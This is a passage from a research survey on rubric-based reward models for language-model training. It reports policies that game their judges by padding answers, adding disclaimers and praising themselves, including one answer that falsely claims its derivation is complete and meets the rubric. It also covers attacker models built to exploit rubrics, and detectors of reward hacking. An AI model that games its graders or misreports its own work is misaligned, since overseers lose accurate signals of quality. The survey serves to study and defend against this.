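All of these methods adjust a few broad objectives. If the adjustable part of the reward has no term for most of what matters in an answer, changing one term can shift the rest without anyone noticing. RewardAnything allows much more varied instructions, and Yu and colleagues trained one policy with it. They wrote a single principle about refusing harmful requests gently, offering alternatives and not refusing harmless requests, and used it as the only source of reward to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,000 prompts. The policy wrongly refused slightly fewer harmless requests, and more of its necessary refusals were constructive. It also did better than a policy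 trained with a single-score reward model, but that comparison changes the whole reward model. Training two policies with RewardAnything on different principles would have isolated the effect of the wording.

### From a constitution to 89 weights

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, started with a reward based on the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should behave. They meant the reward to cover everything a general assistant should do. They then changed a few weights and trained policies on the result.

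Claude Opus 4.7 turned the document into criteria, each with a definition, a scoring scale, a supporting quotation and notes for the judge. Over several rounds of revision, the researchers tried to make each criterion measure one behaviour, with a higher score always meaning more of it. For example, they replaced a criterion for political balance with two criteria, one for how fully an answer argues the liberal side and one for how fully it argues the conservative side. A single scale would have given the same middle score to an answer that develops both positions and one that develops neither.

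Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, needed a different procedure because praise is sometimes deserved. The judge removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a fresh answer from the same model, and scores how far the original answer moved towards the user's wishes. A separate criterion, "performative independence", covers movement away from them.

The full rubric has 329 criteria, about 60% of them on avoiding harm and being helpful. Many rarely applied to the prompts in the experiments, so the researchers used 89 active criteria, which were those whose scores varied enough to be informative and those they planned to adjust.

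They repeated the whole experiment with three open models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored a pool of answers on the 89 criteria. It then read the full constitution and picked the best answer in the pool, then the best of those remaining, until it had ranked them all. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores, and the weights are the ones that make these rankings most probable under the Plackett–Luce model:

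$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{89} \beta_i\, g_i(x,y), \qquad P(y \text{ picked from } S) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y' \in S} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

Here $g_i$ is the score on criterion $i$, $\beta_i$ is its weight, and $S$ is the set of answers still available. When two answers remain, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The weights are the same for every prompt, so the reward doesn't need a gate like ArmoRM's.

On harmful requests, the fitted rewards for Gemma and Qwen agreed with five ordinary reward models about as well as those models agreed with one another. The fitted reward for GPT-OSS agreed less, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.45. Agreement was lower on the other tasks.

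### Turning two of the dials

Gaebler and colleagues adjusted the fitted reward $r_0$ as follows:

$$r' = r_0 + \frac{\beta_{\text{lean}}}{2}\,\sigma_{\text{pol}}\,(g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{left}}) + \beta_{\text{help}}\,\sigma_{\text{harm}} \sum_{i \in H} g_i$$

The scores $g_{\text{right}}$ and $g_{\text{left}}$ measure conservative and liberal argument, and $H$ contains four helpfulness criteria. Each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the original reward over the relevant answers, so that a given setting is roughly comparable across models.

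Suppose $\sigma_{\text{pol}}$ is 2 and a political question has three candidate answers. A argues both sides equally, while B and C score higher on conservative argument than on liberal argument, B by one point and C by three.

| $\beta_{\text{lean}}$ | A | B | C | Selected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 | A |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | B |
| 3 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 11.0 | C |

At the highest setting, C ranks first even though its original reward is three points lower than A's. Any weaknesses C has on the other criteria also enter the training data.

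For each of 1,000 political questions and 1,000 harmful requests, the researchers selected the highest-scoring answer from a pool. They fine-tuned the model on these answers and on 500 general examples, which were included to preserve its ability to follow instructions. They repeated this for each combination of weights, using the same prompts and pools. GPT-5.6 Luna then judged the trained models' answers to new prompts.

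Raising $\beta_{\text{lean}}$ moved all three models towards conservative positions, and lowering it moved them towards liberal ones. The same shift appeared on seven topics absent from training, including abortion, guns and climate. The trained models covered a range comparable to that of existing open and commercial models, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of the existing models' range. The trained models' range depends partly on the answer pools, because the researchers had instructed the models to write answers arguing strongly for each side, and training selects those answers at extreme settings.

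Raising $\beta_{\text{help}}$ made all three models more helpful and more harmful, including on categories of harmful request left out of training, such as mental manipulation. This is unsurprising because the researchers used only requests for which the more helpful of two existing answers was also the less safe one, so the pools contained few answers that were helpful without being harmful. The result is still useful because changing one number moved the models along this trade-off, with no need to collect new preferences for each setting.

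This effect is hard to predict from the names of the four helpfulness criteria, which include treating the user as an intelligent adult and engaging as a brilliant friend would. The weights of the harm criteria did not change. A developer who raised the helpfulness weights to get warmer, more respectful answers could also get a model that complies more often with dangerous requests.

### Side effects

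The two adjustments were largely independent. Changing political lean had little effect on harmfulness, and raising the weight on helpfulness mostly preserved the order of the models from liberal to conservative. The main exception was Gemma, whose most conservative versions became more liberal as that weight rose.

Some of this independence comes from the data. Political questions and harmful requests came from separate pools, and few answers to a harmful request argue for either political side, so the political weights could rarely change which of those answers won. The experiment does show that training on slanted political answers didn't change how the models handled harmful requests. It is a weaker test of whether weights can separately control two qualities that compete within the same answer, such as accuracy and brevity.

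Gaebler and colleagues tested general ability with 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 200 prompts from IFEval. MMLU scores stayed broadly stable. On IFEval, Gemma usually scored above its untrained version, while Qwen and GPT-OSS scored below theirs. These differences varied more between models than between weight settings, so the fine-tuning itself probably caused most of them. With 200 questions and a score near 80%, the margin of error is between 5 and 6 points, so small losses would be hard to detect.

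MMLU is also poor at detecting the side effects that worry researchers most. Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty that left MMLU accuracy unchanged but lowered accuracy on open-ended trivia from 56% to 41%. They recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy after any correction to a reward. Gaebler and colleagues measured sycophancy only in a separate experiment and report no figures for length or confidence.

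### A bias that the weights revealed

The sycophancy experiment began with an error in the reward fitted to Gemma's rankings, which put a positive weight on sycophancy. The constitution discourages sycophancy, and Gemma had been given it before ranking the answers. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The error was visible as a coefficient with the wrong sign, whereas in an ordinary reward model someone would have had to suspect the bias and build a test for it.

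With 89 scores, some of them correlated, a regression can give sycophancy a positive weight because it accompanies something else that Gemma preferred, so the coefficient suggests a cause to investigate but doesn't establish it. A developer who never wants to reward sycophancy can reverse the sign without knowing the cause.

The researchers asked models to rate poems and mathematical solutions from 1 to 5 after a user said they liked or disliked the work. Each prompt's pool contained one answer for each rating. If a user says they love a poem that the model would rate 3 without knowing their opinion, a rating of 5 counts as sycophancy and a 1 as performative independence. The adjusted reward penalises both, so it favours the answer that gives 3.

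In all three models, a stronger penalty substantially reduced the gap between ratings of the same work under the two opinions. The gap also shrank for written arguments, which were not in the training data. At the strongest settings, the gap was smaller than in the existing models tested, but it did not disappear, partly because a sycophantic answer that the judge fails to recognise can be selected even when the penalty is very large.

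Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version of the reward in which desirable behaviours couldn't have negative weights and undesirable ones couldn't have positive weights. The results were similar. Constraining the weights this way rules out sign errors in advance, at least for criteria that are clearly good or bad. They left the two political criteria unconstrained.

### A bias that the rubric could not express

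In the sycophancy experiment, the biased preference entered the reward because the rubric had a criterion for it. The gender experiment tested a bias with no matching criterion. A model read a description of a person and recommended one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers changed only the name and pronouns and counted how often the recommendation matched the stereotype. They then flipped a growing share of the preference labels that went against the stereotype, until every label favoured it.

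Five ordinary reward models fine-tuned on these labels passed the bias on to the policies trained on their selections. These policies even became more stereotyped when recommending films, a task not in the training data. Policies trained with the rubric reward changed little, whether or not its weights had sign constraints.

The reward's input explains this result. An ordinary reward model reads the whole text, so it can learn to prefer one job for Ashley and another for Michael. The rubric reward receives only 89 scores. One of them measures discrimination by how far the recommendation differs from a new one made after removing the person's gender, but it doesn't record which gender benefits.

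Suppose the jobs are dental hygienist and electrician, and the model recommends hygienist when it doesn't know the person's gender. The discrimination scores might then be:

| Recommendation | Ashley | Michael |
|---|---|---|
| Dental hygienist | 0 | 0 |
| Electrician | 3 | 3 |

A negative weight on this score selects hygienist for both people, and a positive weight selects electrician for both. Either way, one of the two recommendations matches the stereotype, the same 50% that a model ignoring names would produce. No weight on this criterion can favour the stereotype for both people, however biased the labels are.

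The bias could still enter through other criteria. If a rubric rewarded recommendations that suit the person, and the judge shared the stereotype, the reward would reflect it. Restricting the reward to the criteria also excludes any useful information they miss.

The comparison between reward models was slightly uneven. The ordinary models' extra training used only hiring pairs, any of which could have been corrupted. The rubric reward was fitted to hiring pairs and to unchanged rankings from the other three tasks, so at most a quarter of its rankings were corrupted. The structural argument doesn't depend on this difference, but the unchanged rankings may have helped the rubric reward.

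### What fixed pools leave out

Gaebler and colleagues trained each policy by imitation, on answers that existed before the weights changed. Training did not use scores of the policy's own answers, so the policy could not search for answers that exploit the judge. They chose this design to isolate the effect of the weights, and acknowledge that results may differ under stronger optimisation. There is already evidence that changing the weights controls a model less reliably under GRPO.

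Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. A program checked both, so judge error could not affect the rewards. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length, expecting the model to write longer answers where that helped. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of answers over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25. The length reward was so much easier to earn that the model maximised it at almost any weight.

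To remedy this, they gave the length reward only for correct answers, a condition similar to the gate on brevity that Li, Woo and colleagues proposed. Lowering the length reward's weight then steadily increased the share of long answers, as a developer would expect. Rubrics have the same imbalance, since mentioning a side effect is much easier than getting a diagnosis right.

GRPO can also cancel a weight completely. Suppose the answers in a group differ on only one criterion, with weight $w$. The differences in reward and the group's standard deviation are then both proportional to $w$, so $w$ cancels when GRPO divides one by the other, and the policy receives the same signal whether the weight is 1 or 10. The weight matters only in groups where several criteria vary. GDPO, the training method that Liu and colleagues propose, normalises each reward separately and applies the weights afterwards,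 which preserves more of their effect.

Modest differences between weights may have little effect. *RUBAS* (2026) trained AI agents to act safely, using either weights that a judge wrote for each task or one fixed set for all tasks. Across three models, the fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, and usefulness differed by at most one point. This experiment compared two reasonable ways of setting weights and didn't try to push behaviour in a chosen direction, so it doesn't contradict the large shifts that Gaebler and colleagues produced with deliberately strong settings.

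Coverage is the other open problem. Gaebler and colleagues adjusted the weights of only eight of the 89 active criteria, and ran each setting once. The 240 inactive criteria played no part in the reward, and neither did any behaviour that the constitution doesn't mention. They point out that an omitted behaviour can't be controlled directly, and that optimisation pressure may shift to it. The starting policy also matters. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction to the same reward model can succeed with one starting policy and make another worse. Three different models gave similar results, which is reassuring, but all three learned from fixed pools.

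## How do trained models gain rubric reward without getting better?

In GRPO, the policy generates new answers during training instead of choosing from a fixed pool, so it can find answers that score well without being better. The judge may wrongly mark a criterion as met, or it may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something important. A more accurate judge reduces only the first problem.

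*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which researchers at the data company Scale AI published in May 2026, measures these two problems separately.

### One judge for training, three for checking

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the reward was a weighted sum of the training judge's verdicts. In each field, they trained one policy with GPT-4o mini as the training judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, and kept everything else the same.

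Three reference judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the policies' answers against the same rubrics. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with their majority verdict 92% of the time in both fields. GPT-4o mini agreed 83% of the time in medicine and 76% in science, and it tended to be too generous. In science, it wrongly gave credit in 19.8% of its verdicts and wrongly withheld it in 4.4%.

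On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had graded, the reference judges scored a macro F1 of 0.79 to 0.81 against the experts. GPT-OSS-120B did as well, at 0.80, while GPT-4o mini scored about 0.75. So when the reference judges disagree with GPT-OSS-120B, the reference judges may sometimes be wrong.

### How much of the new credit is false

To separate real improvement from exploitation of the judge, the researchers looked only at criteria that the policy had just started to get credit for. Every 25 training steps, they compared verdicts on 300 test prompts with those at the previous checkpoint and computed the exploitation rate:

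$$\text{exploitation rate} \;=\; \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over all criteria. $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the training judge credits it now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and $J$ is 1 if all three reference judges reject it. Suppose the training judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three reference judges reject only the one worth 5. The exploitation rate is then 5/10, or 50%. The measure is conservative because a credit that only two reference judges reject doesn't count as exploitation.

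| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the credit the policy was gaining was false. Larger policies showed the same pattern. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with GPT-4o mini, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

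The starting values are harder to interpret than the rise. A judge that scores a borderline criterion inconsistently will sometimes switch from "not met" to "met" even though the policy has learned nothing, and each switch counts as new credit. The rate is also a share, so it can rise because real gains are shrinking, even if the amount of false credit stays the same. Something like this probably happened in medicine. The policy trained with GPT-4o mini improved at first, with its score from the reference judges rising from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, but that score slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while the training judge's score kept rising. *Rubric Dropout* tracks a related quantity that doesn't depend on which credit is new, the share of all criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied but a stronger judge rejects.

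Results on HealthBench, which used a different grader, were similar. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o mini as the judge rose from 0.214 before training to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 over the last 250 steps. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. By this measure, even training with the exploited judge produced a better policy than no training.

### Three kinds of judge error

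The four runs produced 53,447 false credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 compared the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence explaining the training judge's mistake without mentioning the topic. The researchers grouped these sentences into three kinds of error. The examples here are invented.

| Error | Share | The criterion requires | The answer that gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial satisfaction | 36.0% | a treatment and its main risk | names only the treatment |
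| Implied content | 34.6% | a statement that antibiotics don't work on viruses | recommends rest and fluids for a cold |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | how a drug lowers blood pressure | says the drug is for blood pressure |

The judge often gave credit for criteria that were only partly met, even though it was supposed to return "true" under the grading prompt only if an answer met every part of a criterion. In nearly all of these cases, the criterion combined two requirements and the answer met only one.

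GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. The researchers conclude that the errors come from the difficulty of checking rubrics, not from a particular model's weaknesses. That may be right, although one model wrote all the descriptions, and its phrasing could make different errors look alike.

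*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested whether judges notice that required content is missing. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion during training, deleting whatever the criterion required and leaving the general statements in place. GPT-4o mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In a control that deleted general statements and left the required content, the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. Deleting the required content therefore lowered the rate of credit by only 11 to 25 percentage points more than deleting general statements did.

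The 82.0% probably overstates how often GPT-4o mini overlooks a deletion, because some of the original credits were presumably already false and left nothing relevant to delete. The distinction hardly matters for training, though, since the policy receives the credit either way.

A single false credit can reverse what the policy learns from an answer. Suppose four answers to a prompt score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.5, so GRPO reinforces the first answer. If 0.2 of that answer's score was false credit, its correct score is 0.4 and the group's mean is 0.45, so GRPO should have made it less likely. In Fan and Yoon's training runs on HealthBench, the training judge's score rose while the scores from three stronger judges fell. In the Scale AI runs with GPT-4o mini, by contrast, the reference scores rose before levelling off.

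### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Computing the exploitation rate requires three frontier models at every checkpoint. The Scale AI researchers also propose the self-internalization gap, a signal that takes less compute and needs no judge. It assumes that a policy that has learned what good answers contain should write much the same answer with or without seeing the rubric.

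At each checkpoint, the policy receives a prompt $x$ together with its rubric $C$ and writes ten answers. The researchers then compute how probable the policy finds each answer $o$ with the rubric and without it:

$$\Delta \;=\; \operatorname{mean}\left[\frac{\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)}{\text{number of tokens in } o}\right]$$

Suppose the log-probability per token averages −0.6 with the rubric and −1.0 without it. The gap is the second average minus the first, or −0.4. If training raises the average without the rubric to −0.8, the gap narrows to −0.2. The gap would average zero if the rubric made no difference to what the policy writes.

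Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the reference judges' score at 0.91 to 0.97. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the gap narrowed until the middle of training, then levelled off or widened again. With GPT-OSS-120B, it kept narrowing to the end. In every run, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the reference score's peak. The training judge's score, by contrast, always peaked at or near the final checkpoint, so tracking it would not have led anyone to stop training early.

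High correlations are easy to get here, since any two curves that rise and then flatten at about the same time will correlate strongly. The agreement on when to stop is better evidence, but it comes from a handful of runs with one random seed each. The benefit of stopping at the right time was also small. On the medical prompts, across three policy sizes, choosing the checkpoint by the training judge's score lost between 0.45% and 1.81% in reference score, while choosing it by the gap lost at most 0.13%.

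A more basic limit is that the signal compares the policy with what the policy would write to satisfy the rubric. If the rubric is incomplete, the policy can close that gap and still get worse. The medical run with GPT-OSS-120B seems to be an example.

### When the judge is right and the answer is worse

In that run, the training judge and the reference judges tracked each other closely, and the gap kept narrowing. To see whether the answers had improved, the researchers had the same three reference judges compare the trained policy with the original model on 500 prompts, both with and without the rubric. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

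The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. Answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

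These judges were somewhat biased against long answers. Their prompt told them to count false claims, and to rate an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter one that is fully accurate. The correctness scale also depended on the number of errors regardless of length, with one or two minor errors earning a 5 and five or more earning a 1. A long answer therefore scores lower than a short one with the same proportion of errors. When individual prompts were followed through training, higher rubric scores went with more false claims, but hardly at all with a larger share of claims being false. The trained policy seems to make more mistakes mainly because it makes more claims, not because it knows less medicine. The added mistakes are still bad for a patient, who can't tell which claims are wrong.

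Using a better judge during training reduced the loss of quality. In medicine, overall quality as rated by GPT-5.4 alone fell 2.26 points when the training judge was GPT-4o mini and 0.95 points when it was GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the falls were 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. But even the best of the four policies, the science policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, won only 37.6% of comparisons with its original model.

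### Rubrics mostly ask for content

The researchers' explanation starts with what the rubrics check. They had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for the 500 medical prompts into those that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and those that penalise faults, such as errors or invented details. The first group carried 90.2% of the weight and the second 8.6%. This imbalance is natural, because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should include but not every way an answer might mislead, ramble or overstate.

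| Criteria | Share of weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for content | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Penalise faults | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The largest increase was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can add "consult your doctor" to almost any answer, so this reward is among the easiest to gain.

Rubric criteria that ask for content can also check accuracy. About half of the total weight was on specific assertions, such as how a condition changes the blood, which an answer must get right to earn credit. The rest of the answer goes unchecked. If a policy guesses at ten facts and the rubric lists four of them, it can earn credit for those four without losing any for errors in the other six.

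The weights alone can't account for the reversal. By the table's figures, content criteria raised the trained policy's score by about 13.4 points (0.902 × 14.9) and fault criteria lowered it by 0.2. If each group had carried half of the weight, the same answers would still have scored about 6 points higher than the original model's. Scores on the fault criteria barely fell, even though the judges without a rubric reported a decline. On the subset that checks whether an answer is free of errors, scores even rose slightly, from 36.2% to 39.1%, which is hard to reconcile with the lower correctness ratings. Either these criteria miss most of the faults or the judges without a rubric exaggerate them, and I suspect some of both.

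HealthBench allows a rough comparison because its rubrics put more of their weight (22.5%) on faults. On its prompts, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, its correctness by 0.42 and its conciseness by 1.38. The reversal was also less common. Among prompts where both panels had a majority for one answer, the judges with the rubric favoured the trained policy and those without it favoured the original on 33%, compared with 70% on the researchers' own prompts. This fits the explanation, which predicts a smaller reversal when the imbalance is smaller. But the prompts differ as well as the rubrics, and the policy had trained on neither HealthBench's prompts nor its rubrics.

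The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. They didn't train a policy on rubrics with more fault criteria to see whether its answers stayed accurate and short. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the damage to the weighted sum, and reports that reweighting the criteria didn't undo it. The two explanations are compatible, because the more content criteria a rubric has, the more a weighted sum can reward added content.

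### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, researchers can't be sure which of a judge's many biases a policy has found. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a test environment that gets around this by adding one known bias on purpose:

$$\text{reward} \;=\; \text{clean judge's score} \;+\; 0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if a separate judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The policy trains on the sum, but the researchers record the two parts separately to see when they diverge. The four features were certain words or phrases (such as "empower"), pleasantries, a rigid three-part format, and self-praise, where the answer commends itself or says it meets the requirements.

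Qwen3-4B was trained with each bias on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias, and the clean score levelled off or fell while the total reward rose. In the other two runs, the policy never discovered the bias (pleasantries on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench), perhaps because such features are rare in those kinds of answer.

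The researchers dated the start of hacking to the step at which two things had happened: the biased and clean scores had clearly separated, and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. These dates varied widely:

| Planted bias | Dataset | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantries | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Words or phrases | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Words or phrases | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
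| Format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature and good answers tended to occur together in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value of 1 means no connection, and 0.5 means that the odds of finding the feature were half as high in good answers as in poor ones. Features with a low ratio took longest to become common. The proposed explanation is that training on real quality also reinforces whatever tends to accompany it, so a feature that is already common in good answers starts being reinforced earlier. This evidence comes from only six runs, and the ratio leaves out how often the feature appeared at the start. The researchers suggest that this initial frequency explains the two runs without hacking.

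Once a policy finds a bias, it seems to exploit it more slowly if the rewarded feature is harder to produce. In five of the six runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was the three-part format, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 didn't make the format spread faster. This is reasonable evidence about the format, but one exception can't establish a general rule.

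Self-praise was slow to appear and did the most damage. The policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. The other two biases exploited there erased most of the gain from training but left the policy slightly above its starting point. A general benchmark could easily have missed this damage, since several of the hacked policies scored about as well on Arena-Hard as before. The researchers suggest that Arena-Hard's judge may reward the same features.

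The clean score also comes from a language model, Qwen3.5-27B. Two of the researchers checked it by hand at 24 points in training, and their scores differed from it by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That difference is too small to explain large divergences, though the two researchers were not independent checkers.

Because CHERRL identifies the training step at which hacking began, it can also be used to test hacking detectors. The paper introduces an agent that reads only the training log (prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores) and compares early answers with later ones. Its estimates of when hacking began were off by a total of 120 steps across six runs. General coding agents given the same logs were off by 198 to 420 steps. A simpler monitor that looked at fixed samples missed the hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so this test can't measure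 how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Self-praise that nobody planted

A bonus of 0.5 for one feature is much larger and more clear-cut than most real biases. But in *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that self-praise also emerged without such a bonus in policies trained on science questions. They first trained one policy to imitate answers that a larger model had written with access to the rubric, then trained it on a rubric reward with Qwen3-32B as the judge. After 600 steps, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers for referring to the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure or length.

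The judge gave full marks to one of these answers, which was supposed to derive a result in physics. It stated that the derivation was complete, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric's criteria.

Wang and colleagues had the same judge grade the flagged answers again, with an instruction not to accept such claims as evidence. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A second policy, which had learned from the larger model's feedback on its own answers before the same kind of reward training, fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. However, only flagged answers were graded again, and the search had flagged just 1.7% of the second policy's answers, so its score could hardly have moved even if the new instruction was too strict. The search had flagged 75.2% of the first policy's answers, and this difference suggests that habits a policy picks up before reward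 training help determine which of the judge's weaknesses it finds.

### Rubrics that reward a dishonest answer

A generated rubric can be incomplete or, worse, require something false. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, looked for the second problem using 169 tasks, each with a few documents and a request for a definite conclusion that they don't support. In one, the user wants the exact probability that a drug prevents a disease, but the documents report no prevention trials. An honest answer has to explain that nobody can derive the figure from this evidence.

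A language model writes a rubric from the question and the documents, with no hint that the task is impossible. Another model, the attacker, reads the rubric and writes an answer to score as highly as possible. A judge scores this answer and a prepared honest one. Finally, a checker compares the attacker's answer with a certificate, which lists what the documents allow an answer to claim. The rubric counts as exploited if

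$$\text{score}(\text{attack}) \ge \text{score}(\text{honest answer}) \quad\text{and the attack violates the certificate.}$$

In the drug example, the rubric gave full marks on one criterion for answering "0.0%", on the reasoning that no trials meant no effect. The attacker gave that figure and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

Across 150 tasks, the share of rubrics that attackers exploited ranged from 8% for those written by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4-mini. For the three Claude models with results broken down by task type, the exploits were concentrated in tasks with insufficient evidence, where the rates were 52% to 60%. There were none in tasks where the documents contradicted the question's premise. Rubric writers apparently find it much easier to recognise that a claim is false than that the evidence is insufficient to answer the question.

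On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics written directly from the certificates were never exploited, but the checker uses the same certificates, which partly guarantees this result. A generic rubric that favoured decisive, well-cited answers failed on 64% of these tasks, and seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that failed at least as often. Qin and colleagues suggest that a detailed criterion such as "state the threshold" can help an attacker by specifying exactly which unsupported claim will earn the marks.

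Asking for better rubrics helped somewhat. Adding a sentence that told the rubric writer to reward faithful handling of the evidence lowered the rates for three models from 36% to 22%, 42% to 36% and 67% to 49%. Only the last drop was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the three comparisons.

These percentages depend heavily on which model does the checking. On one set of 45 tasks, with the rubrics, attacks and scores held fixed, Claude Opus 5 found 33% exploited, Gemini 3.8 Flash 67% and GPT-5.6-sol 76%. Gemini and GPT also flagged the cases that Opus flagged, so the three checkers differ in strictness but agree on clear violations. None of these rates is a reliable estimate of how often rubrics are bad.

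The attacks are also harsher than ordinary training, in which the policy doesn't see the rubric and nobody tells it to ignore honesty. In a small test without an attacker, Qin and colleagues had a model write five answers to each of 18 difficult tasks without seeing the rubric, then kept the answer that scored highest on the rubric. That answer was honest on all 13 tasks where the model had written at least one honest answer. On the other five tasks, none of the answers was honest. Choosing from five answers applies far less optimization pressure than thousands of GRPO updates, so this doesn't show that such rubrics are safe to train on.

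## Which defences reduce gaming, and at what cost?

A stronger training judge gives less false credit, and the self-internalization gap can indicate when to stop training, but neither adds missing requirements to the rubric. Other defences repair the rubric before training, revise it during training, change how verdicts become a reward, or discard verdicts that the judge can't reproduce. Each has a drawback, usually extra calls to a language model or a reward that is harder to interpret.

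### Attacking the rubric before the policy does

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for gaps in a rubric before training starts. Their system, RubricArmor, begins with a rubric that a language model wrote from the prompt alone, then repeats four steps for up to seven rounds:

1. An attacker model writes an answer meant to pass every criterion while failing the task, and describes the failure.
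2. A judge grades the answer on each criterion. The attack counts only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the failure is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands if the attacker's answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewer model finds the other valid criteria intact.

The process ends early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. It gets full marks from a rubric that checks only the capital, so the repaired rubric also checks the location.

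Yang and colleagues first tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Using rubrics straight from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the judge picked the better answer 70.1% of the time. Repaired rubrics raised this to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer, averaging 4.66 criteria on one benchmark, up from 4.36. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker described possible failures without writing answers, so asking a model to criticise its own rubric achieves little unless the judges also have a complete answer to check.

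They then trained three small policies with GRPO on 2,000 real user prompts, again with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. These are the policies' win rates on Arena-Hard, adjusted for length and formatting:

| Policy | Before training | Unrepaired rubrics | Repaired rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.6 | 28.1 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 54.1 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 72.5 | 75.6 |

Repairing the rubrics added 1.8 to 2.6 points on HealthBench's hard subset, whose criteria weren't used in training. Yang and colleagues fairly call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because they didn't measure false credit during training, and a better rubric can raise scores without being harder to exploit. GPT-4.1, which judged the trained policies, is also closely related to the training judge and may share its weaknesses.

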